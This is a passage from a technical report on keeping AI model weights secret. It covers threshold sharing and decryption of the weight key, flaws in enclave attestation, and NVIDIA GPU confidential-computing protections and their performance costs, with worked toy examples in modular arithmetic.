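Registration also helps against attacks on the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who examined seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented a relay attack in which the client encrypts its data to a malicious server. If the holder expects one particular chip, the attacker can't simply substitute another, but can still attack the expected one.

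The blockchain networks originally aimed to let anyone with a valid attestation join. The Ritual employee found that every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already restricted who could join or added restrictions afterwards. Secret Network now admits nodes hosted on Microsoft Azure without manual approval, because Microsoft's signature shows where they run. Other nodes must be on an approved list or win a vote.

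A list of registered machines gives no protection if the attack happens on one of them. A technician who installs an interposer in the developer's own data centre produces forged attestations from a chip that the holders expect to see. So does a remote intruder who uses Mior on a registered server.

### Evidence of physical custody

A developer that rents servers may not know which chips it will get, so it needs the cloud provider to vouch for them. A normal attestation doesn't provide that assurance. The Ritual employee points out that anyone can download the firmware that Google publishes for its TDX virtual machines, run it at home, and get an attestation that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

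*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares two remedies. In Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, the operator signs a statement that it controls the processor with a particular identifier. If someone steals that processor's attestation key, the operator can reset the processor, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless. Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies, sends people to confirm that a machine is where its operator says it is. This works without the operator's signature but requires a visit for every processor.

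*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automated version. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that records which software the machine started. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its buildings. The share holder then asks for a TPM report as well as the enclave's attestation and checks that the two describe the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. It doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which records measurements only at launch, leaving too little to compare with the TPM's record.

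The proof assumes that the attacker can't forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail makes that possible. An attacker with a stolen Intel key might combine a forged processor report with a genuine TPM report from a rented server. To prevent this, the holder would also need the provider to certify which processor belongs with which TPM.

Relying on custody evidence also means trusting whoever signs it. The design assumes that the cloud provider won't tamper with its own machines because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That seems plausible for ordinary customers' data, but less so if the provider is developing a competing AI model or if a government orders it to cooperate and keep silent.

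### Revocation after a theft

A holder can remove a compromised chip from its list within minutes, but only after someone discovers the compromise. An attacker with a working forgery needs a few seconds to collect three shares. Revoking the chip then prevents the next release, but the attacker already has the key. Secret Network also couldn't change its master secret when the researchers reported the flaw, and its developers had to start building that feature afterwards.

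The developer should therefore decide in advance what happens when researchers publish a new attack. SGX.Fail suggests that Secret Network freeze registrations automatically on such news. The holders of the weight key's shares could similarly stop all automatic releases to servers with the affected processors until someone has examined the attack. Servers already running would continue, but any that restarted would stay down, so the developer needs spare capacity on another make of processor. Without it, outages will create strong pressure to lift the freeze before a fix arrives.

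The responses differ mainly in which attacker they stop:

| Response | Attacker uses a machine they bought | Someone tampers with a registered server | Intruder controls a registered server's host software and firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of registered chips | Stops the attack | No effect | No effect |
| Signed custody evidence | Stops the attack if it names the processor | Helps only if the custodian keeps the person out | No effect |
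| Minimum firmware version | No effect on interposers | No effect on interposers | Stops the attack once a fix exists, but not on Milan |
| Revoking the chip | Prevents later releases | Prevents later releases | Prevents later releases |

### Signal's SVR3

Another response is to spread the shares over different makes of hardware, so that one flaw can't expose them all. Signal, the encrypted messaging service, designed Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3) on this principle. It protects a secret that a user needs to restore account data after losing a phone. SVR3 uses three kinds of enclave in three companies' clouds: Intel SGX at Microsoft Azure, AMD SEV-SNP at Google Cloud, and Nitro at AWS. Recovery works roughly as follows:

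1. The user enters a PIN on the new phone.
2. The phone verifies each enclave's attestation and sends it a disguised form of the PIN.
3. Each enclave computes an answer with a key of its own and counts the attempt. It allows only a limited number, so an outsider can't try every PIN.
4. The phone combines the three answers and recovers the secret.

An attacker who breaks into the Intel enclave can ignore its limit on attempts, but can't test any PIN without responses from the other two enclaves. A flaw like Mior, which affects only AMD, has the same limited effect.

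A single physical attack can work against more than one of the three technologies. TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both Intel and AMD. Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way the other two do, and the Ritual employee concludes that it offers no protection from an AWS insider with physical access. Much of SVR3's strength against physical attacks therefore comes from the three companies having separate buildings and staff. An attacker with an interposer would have to get into both Microsoft's and Google's data centres, and would also need help from an insider at AWS.

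### When all the shares meet in one enclave

A developer could copy this arrangement by running holder 1's share service on Intel hardware, holder 3's on AMD and holder 5's on Nitro. This would protect the shares in storage, because a thief would need to break all three platforms. But each time the model loads, the three services send their shares to one combiner. If the combiner runs in an Intel TDX enclave, an attacker who forges a single TDX attestation can collect all three shares, whatever hardware they came from.

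SVR3 avoids this because the secret returns to the user's phone. The enclaves must attest to the phone, which belongs to the person entitled to the secret. With model weights, the machine that receives the secret must attest to the holders.

| What the attacker breaks | Signal's SVR3 | Weight key with three makes of share service |
|---|---|---|
| One make of enclave that stores a part | One part of each user's protection | One share |
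| The place where the parts come together | One user's secret | The wrapping key, and every weight key under it |

Making each holder release its share only to its own make of enclave would not solve the problem, because no single machine could then collect the three shares needed to reassemble the key. Moving the combiner from Intel to AMD would only mean that the attacker has to forge an AMD attestation instead of an Intel one.

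Varying the evidence that the holders require is more useful than varying their hardware. All five should check the attestation, but three could also demand something that a stolen attestation key can't produce. Holder 3, for example, might require a restart order signed by two operators with smartcards, and holder 4 might ask a guard at the data centre to confirm that the server is in its sealed rack. A forged attestation alone would then yield at most two shares. The additional checks need people, so they suit a research model with eight releases a month better than a fleet with 33 a day.

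These checks protect against a false request for the key, but they don't help if the request is real and the enclave leaks. An attacker who has put an interposer in a registered server can wait for a planned restart, let the operators and the guard approve it, and try to read the wrapping key from the genuine combiner's memory. To keep the wrapping key out of that memory, the holders would have to use their shares without ever sending them to the combiner.

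## Decrypting without rebuilding the key

In threshold decryption, each holder applies its share to the wrapped weight key and sends only the result. The combiner recovers the weight key from three such results without ever having the wrapping key. An attacker who controls the combiner can still steal the model that is loading, but not the other models whose keys the same wrapping key protects.

### A worked example with the same shares

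Threshold decryption needs a wrapping key that is the private half of a public-key pair. A common choice is ElGamal encryption, which works because raising a number to a power modulo a large prime is easy but working out which power was used is hard. *Secret sharing* gives the formulas for combining ElGamal with Shamir's scheme.

The five holders can keep their shares from the modulo-97 example. Multiplication is now modulo 389, and the generator, the number that everyone raises to powers, is 16. Its powers repeat after 97 steps, so the exponents work modulo 97, as the shares do.

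1. The private key is still 42. The public key is 16^42 = 25, and anyone may know it.
2. To wrap a weight key, the developer picks a random exponent, here 10. The number 16^10 = 216 goes into the ciphertext. The number 25^10 = 164 is the masking value, which the developer hashes to 32 bytes and XORs with the weight key. The developer then erases 10 and 164.
3. When a server needs the model, holders 1, 3 and 5 each raise 216 to the power of their share and return this partial result.
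4. The combiner raises each partial result to the power of that holder's Lagrange coefficient and multiplies the three numbers.

| Holder | Share (stays with the holder) | Partial result | Coefficient | Partial result raised to the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 335 | 14 | 223 |
| 3 | 41 | 80 | 23 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 272 | 61 | 326 |

The product is 223 × 5 × 326 = 363,490 = 934 × 389 + 164. The combiner now has the masking value and can unmask the weight key.

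This works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The shares, weighted by the coefficients, add up to 42 modulo 97, so the combiner has in effect computed 216^42. That equals 25^10, since both are 16^420. The number 42 never appears in the calculation and no share leaves its holder, but the combiner still obtains the result, 164, which is enough to unlock the weight key.

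Anyone can work back from 335 to the share 64 by trying all 97 exponents. A real system uses a group with about 2^256 elements, where no known method on an ordinary computer could recover the share in a practical amount of time. Unlike the secrecy proved for Shamir's scheme, the share's secrecy here depends on the attacker's computing power.

The holders can also generate the private key jointly, without a dealer. Each holder picks a random number, splits it among all five, and then adds up the pieces it receives. The private key is the sum of the five random numbers, but nobody ever computes it.

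### What a compromised combiner can steal

Suppose the developer has wrapped the weight keys of 60 models and checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) under one wrapping key, and an intruder controls the combiner during a single load.

| | Combiner rebuilds the wrapping key | Threshold decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Weight key of the model being loaded | Exposed | Exposed |
| The other 59 weight keys | Exposed | Protected unless three holders answer more requests |
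| Weight keys wrapped later | Exposed | Protected unless three holders answer more requests |
| The holders' shares | All five exposed | None exposed |

Threshold decryption also reduces the clean-up after a theft. If a rebuilt wrapping key is stolen, the developer has to issue new shares and re-encrypt all 60 files, or 24 TB if each is as large as the example. After a theft under threshold decryption, the developer re-encrypts one file and the holders keep their shares.

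Ordinary reconstruction could provide much of this protection if the developer gave every model its own wrapping key. Each holder would then have to store 60 shares and receive another for every new checkpoint, whereas threshold decryption requires only one share per holder. With threshold decryption, a training cluster can also wrap each new checkpoint's key using only the public key, so it needs neither the holders nor a long-term secret. Symmetric designs such as DiSE (Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues, 2019) lack this last advantage because the holders have to take part in encryption as well as decryption (Sinha, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay, *EQuADiSE*, 2026).

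An intruder on the combiner collects the weight key of every model the combiner loads while the intruder is there. If the combiner serves the whole fleet and every server restarts within 30 days, the intruder can collect the keys of all deployed models in that time. Threshold decryption therefore gives the most protection to files that are rarely loaded, such as old checkpoints.

Decrypting this way changes little for the model being loaded. Its weight key still exists whole in one machine's memory, so the earlier precautions against crash dumps, swap and leftover copies still apply. But because the wrapping key never enters the serving enclave's memory, that enclave can combine the partial results itself, and the developer no longer needs a separate enclave for the combiner.

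In principle the weight key could stay split as well. Brandão and Peralta invite schemes in which decryption yields shares of the plaintext instead of the plaintext. Several machines would then have to decrypt the weight file jointly, performing 25 billion AES block operations on split data. At an assumed rate of one million blocks a second, this would take about seven hours, and the server would still need the decrypted weights at the end.

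### Separate keys for parts of the file

If each of 400 parts of the file has its own key, the holders can unwrap the keys one at a time, as an HSM can. This barely helps when one server must load every part, because an intruder who stays for the whole load still collects every key. The keys total 12,800 bytes, which are hardly more difficult for the intruder to send out than a single 32-byte key.

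| Situation | One weight key | 400 part keys |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls the only server throughout the load | Key to the whole model | Keys to the whole model |
| The holders stop answering after 80 seconds | Key to the whole model | Keys to a quarter of the model |
| Four servers each load a quarter, and an intruder controls one | Key to the whole model | Keys to a quarter of the model |

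Stopping after 80 seconds requires detecting the intrusion within that time, and few intrusions are detected that fast. Dividing the model among servers is more promising, but only if the holders enforce the division, for example by refusing any request from the second server for parts other than 101 to 200. Otherwise the intruder can use one server to request all 400 keys.

The example model fits on a single server with eight 80 GB accelerators, so spreading it over four servers would slow it down, with security as the only benefit. A model with two trillion 8-bit weights already needs at least four such servers, so part keys add little overhead. Part keys still don't protect the model against an intruder who has an administrator account on all four servers, or who exploits a flaw in software that all four run.

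### Labels that the combiner can't change

A holder that receives the number 216 can't tell which model it belongs to. An intruder on the combiner could therefore ask for the key of an unreleased model while claiming to load an ordinary one. Keeping a list of forbidden ciphertexts wouldn't prevent this, because an intruder can disguise an ElGamal ciphertext:

1. The holders would refuse to decrypt 216, so the intruder multiplies it by 16^3 = 206 and gets 150 modulo 389.
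2. The intruder submits 150 as the wrapped key of a harmless model.
3. Three holders answer, and their partial results combine to 157.
4. The intruder divides 157 by 25^3 = 65, modulo 389, and gets 164, the masking value of the forbidden model.

Das, Ren and Yang note in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH* that plain threshold ElGamal is secure only against attackers who can't obtain decryptions of ciphertexts they have chosen. A compromised combiner can obtain such decryptions.

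Shoup and Gennaro (2001), in *Securing Threshold Cryptosystems against Chosen Ciphertext Attack*, solved this problem by attaching a label to each ciphertext. For a weight key, the label might identify the model, the version and the part of the file. The ciphertext also contains a proof that ties together the label, the masked weight key and the number 216. An attacker who changed any of them would need a new proof, and creating one requires the random exponent 10, which the developer erased, so the disguised ciphertext 150 would fail the check.

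Every holder has to check the proof before it answers. With ordinary encryption, the sender can add a hash of the label to the message before encrypting it. A single decryption service decrypts the message, compares that hash with a hash of the label it was given, and withholds the message if they differ. Shoup and Gennaro point out that checking after decryption is too late with several holders, because an attacker who collects their partial results has the message before anyone can compare the labels.

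The label shows what a ciphertext is for, but not who is asking to decrypt it or why, so the holders still have to check the requesting machine's attestation. Shoup and Gennaro suggest that the label could also contain the recipient's public key, so that the holders send the result only to that recipient. This suits a recipient with a permanent key better than an enclave that creates a new key pair each time it starts. The list of approved measurements should also stay out of the label, because otherwise the developer would have to wrap the weight key again for every software update.

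A partial result stays useful for a long time. Holder 1 returns 335 whenever it receives 216, so a copy leaked in March can still be combined with the answers of holders 3 and 5 in December. The holders should encrypt each partial result to the enclave's temporary key. If a result leaks anyway, the thief needs only two more to unlock that model. Refreshing the shares prevents the thief from combining the old result with results from the new shares.

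### Proofs that the partial results are correct

Suppose holder 5 uses 57 instead of 58, as in the earlier example of a faulty share. It returns 275 instead of 272, and the combiner gets a masking value of 184 instead of 164. The weight key then comes out wrong, and the result doesn't show that holder 5 caused the error.

Shoup and Gennaro's scheme has each holder prove that it used its real share, with a method due to Chaum and Pedersen. Each holder has a public verification number, which for holder 1 is 16^64 = 55. The holder proves that the same exponent leads from 16 to 55 and from 216 to 335, without revealing the exponent:

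1. Holder 1 picks a random number, say 20, and computes 16^20 = 365 and 216^20 = 35.
2. It hashes the numbers involved to get a challenge, say 7.
3. It computes 20 + 7 × 64 = 468, which is 80 modulo 97, and sends the proof with its partial result.
4. The combiner checks that 16^80 equals 365 × 55^7 (both are 348) and that 216^80 equals 35 × 335^7 (both are 252).

The random number 20 hides the share in the third step. A holder who sent a wrong partial result could pass for at most one of the 97 possible challenges, or at most one in about 2^256 in a real group. The combiner can therefore discard a wrong result, identify the holder who sent it and ask another holder.

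These proofs keep a faulty or malicious holder from blocking a load but, like verifiable secret sharing, do nothing against a malicious combiner.

### Small calculations, but holders must be online

The holders help decrypt only the 32-byte weight key. The server then uses that key to decrypt the 400 GB file by itself at full speed, so the threshold step adds almost nothing to the loading time.

Das and colleagues timed Shoup and Gennaro's scheme in Python on an Apple M4 computer. A holder took 1.9 milliseconds to compute a partial result, and its reply was 224 bytes. Combining the partial results took about a tenth of a second with a threshold parameter of 64, so it should take a few milliseconds with three holders. With 400 part keys, each holder would work for less than a second per load, and all the replies would total about 270 KB.

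The delay comes mainly from the network. In *Thetacrypt*, Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues (2025) built a general threshold service that includes Shoup and Gennaro's scheme and tested it with 7, 31 and 127 machines. As the number of machines grew, network delay came to matter more than the time spent on cryptography. Round trips between their data centres in different parts of the world averaged roughly 100 milliseconds. Decryption takes only one round of messages, so having holders on different continents would add well under a second to a five-minute load.

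A developer who adopts this kind of software should check where it assembles the result. Thetacrypt serves blockchains, where every machine is supposed to obtain the decrypted transaction. In its standard protocol, the machines send one another their partial results, and each can combine them. With a weight key, that would expose the key at all five holders as well as on the server. Thetacrypt also offers direct access to the cryptographic operations, which a developer could use to send the partial results only to the enclave.

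The main practical drawback is that three holders' share services must be online whenever a server restarts, because a holder has to compute a partial result for every wrapped key it hasn't seen before. The holders don't have to communicate with each other, so the combiner can ask all five and use the first three valid replies.

A holder can keep its share in an HSM here too, because computing a partial result is essentially a Diffie–Hellman key agreement, which many HSMs support. The proof of correctness requires another calculation with the share, and the HSM would usually need custom code to do it. To resist an intruder on the holder's machine, the HSM would have to check both the label and the attestation.

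Das and colleagues identify a gap in the security proof for the standard scheme. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses which holders to compromise before the system starts, whereas a real intruder chooses during the attack. Their version closes the gap but requires about twice as much computation from each holder. With five holders, the gap hardly matters because there are only ten ways to choose two of them. Guessing the attacker's choice in advance therefore extends the original proof to the realistic case and weakens its bound by a factor of ten at most. With 127 holders and a threshold of 43, there are far too many combinations for this argument to work.

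### NIST's call and quantum computers

NIST has no standard for threshold decryption, and its current process won't directly produce one. Brandão and Peralta describe the aim as collecting reference material for later recommendations. Teams present a preview, then submit a full package with a specification, open-source code and measurements. The original timetable gave 19 October 2026 as the deadline for packages and about 2027 as the expected date of a first report.

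The third and last round of preview talks ended on 13 October, and NIST had put off confirming the package deadlines until after those talks (NIST, 2026). It lists 60 entries from the three rounds. Most are for other tasks, especially signatures, and only seven name public-key encryption among their categories. Those seven include the lattice-based Amber and Adamas, and THQC, a threshold version of the post-quantum scheme HQC. For now, a developer who wants threshold decryption has to choose a published scheme and pay for an expert review of the code.

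Post-quantum schemes matter for weight keys because a large quantum computer could calculate an ElGamal private key from the public key, without any shares. Someone who copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped weight key today could store them and decrypt them once such a computer exists. Brandão and Peralta report that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption standards by 2035.

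Moving to ML-KEM, NIST's main post-quantum standard for this purpose, isn't straightforward. Brandão and Peralta call a full threshold version too resource-intensive to be practical, because the holders would have to compute hash-like functions jointly on secret data. ML-KEM also checks a ciphertext only after decrypting it, by encrypting the result again. With several holders, this causes the difficulty that Shoup and Gennaro described.

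Until a practical replacement exists, the developer can wrap the weight key twice, once with threshold ElGamal and once with an AES-256 or ML-KEM key held in an ordinary key service. A thief with a quantum computer could break the ElGamal layer without the quorum but would still need the second key. Brandão and Peralta note that the planned ban doesn't rule out such hybrids, which stay secure as long as either scheme does. The key service must also be online for every load, and if its key is lost, the three holders can no longer recover the weights.

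## Why the weights are plaintext on the accelerator

Accelerators can't calculate with encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the server uses the weight key to decrypt the 400 GB file, no matter how the holders release the key. The decrypted weights stay in accelerator memory for as long as the model runs, which is 30 days on a server that restarts monthly. During that time the server needs neither the key nor the holders, and a thief who can read accelerator memory can copy the weights without obtaining any shares.

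### From storage to the arithmetic units

Suppose the example model runs on eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators, which belong to the company's Blackwell generation of GPUs, with every available protection switched on. The weights pass through these places:

| Place | State of the weights | Key that encrypts them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and network | Encrypted | Weight key |
| Enclave memory on the main processor, after decryption | Readable by software in the enclave, encrypted on the memory chips | Processor's memory key |
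| Transfer buffer in ordinary host memory | Encrypted | Session key shared by the GPU and its driver |
| PCIe, the bus between processor and GPU | Encrypted | The same session key |
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | Plaintext | None |
| The GPU's caches and registers | Plaintext | None |

The quorum controls only the weight key. The hardware and the driver create the other keys by themselves at startup.

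The transfer buffer exists because the processor blocks devices from reading an enclave's memory directly. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the driver encrypts each piece of data with AES-GCM and places it in memory that the GPU can also reach. The GPU then copies the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it. Newer processors and GPUs can encrypt the bus traffic in hardware instead, which makes the buffer unnecessary.

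Encrypting the bus traffic slows loading considerably, but the network is usually even slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports transfer rates into a B200 of 3.5 to 10 GB/s with encryption and 51.6 GB/s without. Each of the eight GPUs needs 50 GB, so loading them in parallel takes 5 to 14 seconds with encryption instead of one. Fetching the file over a 10-gigabit link takes more than five minutes.

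The enclave should decrypt the file in small pieces and overwrite each piece once the GPU has it. With 1 GB pieces, the processor's memory never holds more than 1/400 of the plaintext weights. Software that decrypts the whole file before sending it leaves a second complete copy in the enclave, where a crash dump could capture it.

### Why multiplication needs the plain values

A neural network multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products. AES encryption destroys the numerical relations that this depends on. In Galois/Counter Mode, AES combines the data with a stream of key-dependent bytes using bitwise XOR. If a weight is 42 and the stream byte is 101, the stored byte is 79. Multiplying 79 by an input of 3 gives 237, which decrypts to 136 instead of the correct product, 126.

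The GPU also needs the weights repeatedly. Each forward pass, or run through the network, uses the whole model to produce the next token (a word or part of one) for every request in the batch. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, but a large batch still needs most of them. VentureBeat puts the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU at about 8 TB/s. Eight of them can read 64 TB/s, so one pass over 400 GB takes about 6 milliseconds, and the server can make about 160 passes a second, or 14 million a day. VentureBeat gives 22 TB/s for Rubin, the next generation, which would shorten a pass to just over 2 milliseconds.

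Keeping the weights encrypted in memory and decrypting them in software for each pass is therefore infeasible. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of a current server processor decrypts at most about 13.9 GB/s, so decrypting 64 TB/s would take around 4,600 cores. The GPUs can't keep a decrypted copy in their caches either. The main cache of a B200 holds roughly an eighth of a gigabyte, so the caches of all eight GPUs could hold only about 0.25% of the model.

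So either the server decrypts the weights once, when it loads them, or the chip contains circuits that decrypt data as it comes in from memory.

### NVIDIA's confidential computing mode

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100, part of its Hopper generation. The mode extends an enclave on the main processor to the GPU. NVIDIA describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The host switches the mode on and resets the GPU.
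2. The GPU's firmware clears its memory and sets up a hardware firewall before it opens the bus.
3. The driver inside the enclave and the GPU agree on a session key.
4. The enclave checks the GPU's attestation, which traces back to a private key burned into the chip. Only then does the GPU accept work.
5. When the enclave shuts down, the host resets the GPU, and the firmware clears the memory again.

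While the mode is on, most of the GPU's memory is a protected region that neither the host nor a GPU outside the enclave can read over the bus. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the mode disables the chip's debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Remote management tools can still check the card's health but can't read customer data.

These controls matter because a GPU in its normal mode is quite exposed. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an attack called Hermes, which reconstructed neural networks exactly from recorded bus traffic. Another attack, TunnelS, used a modified driver to copy accelerator memory over the bus during idle moments, without interrupting the model. Bus encryption defeats Hermes, and the firewall should block TunnelS.

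The server also has to protect the links between GPUs, since no single B200 can hold 400 GB. Hopper's mode for eight GPUs leaves traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic in hardware, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still limited an enclave to one Blackwell GPU (NVIDIA, 2025). A user in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later confirmed that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink under driver version 590. A share holder should therefore check the driver and firmware versions as well as the GPU model.

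Outsiders can check little of this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design of the H100's mode by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. They could not determine which of two internal security processors switches the mode on and signs attestations, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents contradict each other. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so this uncertainty doesn't affect security, but it shows how much a buyer has to take on trust. The team reported its security findings to NVIDIA.

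Gu, Valdez and colleagues also point out that the enclave on the main processor fully controls the GPU. Anyone who breaks into that enclave can read the weights, however well the GPU is protected. The mode gives no assurance if an attacker forges the processor's attestation, as the TEE.fail researchers did.

### Conflicting accounts of Blackwell's memory

Published papers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) states that the B100, a Blackwell model, introduces HBM encryption. Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell restrict access to the memory but leave its contents in plaintext. Neither statement is based on a measurement. Chrapek and colleagues found no cloud provider offering a B100 in confidential mode, and Jain and colleagues cite another publication.

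NVIDIA's own documents support Jain and colleagues:

- For the H100, NVIDIA says outright that the HBM "is not encrypted" and that the arithmetic units work on plaintext data.
- For Blackwell, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encrypted data that the GPU moves into protected memory, decrypts and then processes. They present NVLink encryption as an improvement over Hopper but mention no HBM encryption.
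- The August 2025 release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, encrypts its traffic to those chips. The entry for the B200 in the same document contains no such statement.

Two passages might suggest that GPU memory is encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer once to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but that sentence also covers Hopper, whose HBM is certainly unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that weights remain encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the hardware encrypts includes only bus transfers, commands to the GPU and NVLink traffic. Their study measured speed and assumed the security properties.

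A designer should therefore treat data in the HBM of a B200 or B300 as plaintext. None of these documents rules out HBM encryption for Blackwell as plainly as NVIDIA did for the H100, so a large buyer should ask NVIDIA to state in writing whether Blackwell encrypts it.

The evidence on Rubin is thinner. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". "Protects" could mean access controls or encryption, but it can't mean encryption for everything on the list, because registers must hold unencrypted values while the chip calculates.

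| | H100 | B200 and B300 | RTX PRO 6000 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| Traffic between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | One GPU per enclave in August 2025 | Inside the protected domain |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | No encryption documented | Encrypted | "Protected", method not stated |

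NVIDIA probably treats the RTX PRO 6000 differently because its memory chips are soldered to the circuit board, where an attacker can reach the wiring. HBM sits in the same package as the processor chip, and NVIDIA calls it secure against "everyday physical attack tools" but puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope.

### What encrypted memory would protect

If a chip encrypts its memory, circuits next to the memory connection decrypt each piece of data as it arrives. Any program allowed to run on the GPU therefore receives plain values when it reads from memory, which it needs in order to run the model. Encryption stops an attacker who bypasses the chip and reads the memory directly, but not one who gets an authorised program to read it.

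| Attack on a server in confidential mode | HBM in plaintext | HBM encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| The host's administrator tries to read GPU memory over the bus | Firewall blocks it | Firewall blocks it |
| Someone attaches a recorder to the bus | Gets ciphertext | Gets ciphertext |
| Someone opens the package and probes the HBM | Gets weights | Gets ciphertext |
| An intruder runs code in the serving enclave | Gets weights | Gets weights |
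| Approved software has a function that exports the model | Gets weights | Gets weights |

Opening the package of a running GPU is difficult, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues note that the dense layers of wiring make such an attack likely to destroy the chip. An attacker would also have to keep the power on, because HBM loses its contents without it, and would get only 50 GB from each of the server's eight GPUs. But a fleet of 1,000 servers has 8,000 GPUs, and every server holds the same weights, so an attacker who works inside the data centre could ruin several chips and try again, as long as nobody investigates the failures. Guards and cameras are the main defence against this attack, as they are against interposers on the main processor's memory.

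NVIDIA already encrypts the memory of one Blackwell card, so Jain and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they argue that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. Encrypting it would still be a large engineering task. A circuit that decrypts one 16-byte block per cycle at 2 GHz handles 32 GB/s, so a GPU with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth would need about 250 of them. By VentureBeat's figures, 8 TB/s is more than four times the bandwidth of the NVLink connections that Blackwell already encrypts.

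A developer who wants encrypted memory today could run the model on an ordinary server processor, but it would be much slower than on GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models inside Intel enclaves, which encrypt their memory, and generally lost less than 10% of throughput on a single processor. One of their two-processor servers had enough memory for a 400 GB model, but its memory modules deliver at most about 600 GB/s. A pass over the weights would therefore take about two-thirds of a second, roughly 100 times as long as on eight Blackwell GPUs. An attacker can also reach that memory with the cheap interposers that defeated Intel's encryption.

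### Slowdowns measured on Blackwell

Confidential mode costs a few percent of throughput when the serving software suits it and more than a third when it doesn't.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the most relevant test, which used a model almost exactly the size of the example. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B, with 397 billion 8-bit weights, on a server with B300 GPUs. It ran the same virtual machine with confidential mode on and off, with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. It left an optional memory-sharing feature off in the baseline, so the performance loss compared with the fastest unprotected setup might be somewhat larger than measured.

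Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested a server with eight B200s. They too compared runs on the same machine and disks, changing only the confidential settings. They restarted the server between runs because leftovers from one test could distort the next. In one early run, a 2% loss had appeared as 16%.

| Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA: 397-billion-weight model, inputs and answers of 1,024 tokens | 2.0–7.5% |
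| NVIDIA: the same model, inputs of 8,192 tokens | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid: 229-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid: the same model on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid: 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid: training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Both sources have a commercial interest in reporting small slowdowns, but their results agree reasonably well, and they publish enough detail for a buyer to repeat the tests. Jain and colleagues cite a slowdown of 10–20%, which is closer to the results for poorly suited workloads. Asad and Grunseid also measured a loss of about 14% when the model's answers were short (256 tokens).

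The arithmetic runs at full speed, but communication is slower because the processor has to encrypt every instruction it sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that this adds about 12 microseconds per instruction. In a synthetic test with about 181 separate instructions per token, the GPU took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded all the instructions in advance and submitted them as a single unit, it took only 4% longer. The other main source of delay is encrypted traffic between GPUs, which software can reduce but not eliminate.

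A fleet of 1,000 servers needs about 37 more servers to do the same work if it loses 3.6% of its throughput, and about 540 more if it loses 35%. A developer who plans to use confidential mode should therefore budget for adapting the serving software, or operators will be tempted to switch the protection off.

### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption could let a server run the model without ever having the plain weights. Its ciphers have a mathematical structure that AES lacks, so adding or multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum or product of the original numbers.

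Computing on encrypted weights has too much overhead for a model of this size. Chrapek and colleagues report an overhead of up to 10,000 times in both computing time and data size, with even small image-recognition networks taking minutes. If that factor applied to the example, a 6-millisecond pass would take about a minute, a 500-token answer would take nearly nine hours, and the encrypted model could occupy 4 million GB.

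Even with faster hardware, homomorphic encryption would have a second problem, because someone has to decrypt the answers. If the developer encrypts the weights under a homomorphic key, the answers come out encrypted under the same key. An intruder on the server could then submit the encrypted weights for decryption and claim they are an answer. The holders could use threshold decryption for the answers, but they would have to verify, thousands of times a second, that each ciphertext came from running the model.

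### Splitting the weights among several machines

In multi-party computation, several machines each hold a share of every weight and compute on them. This would extend the three-of-five rule from the key to the running model, since a thief would have to break into three machines to learn any weight.

A simple case works with the shares from the modulo-97 example. Suppose that 42 is now a weight and the model has to multiply it by an input of 5. Each holder multiplies its own share:

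| Holder | Share of the weight | Share × 5, modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 29 |
| 3 | 41 | 11 |
| 5 | 58 | 96 |

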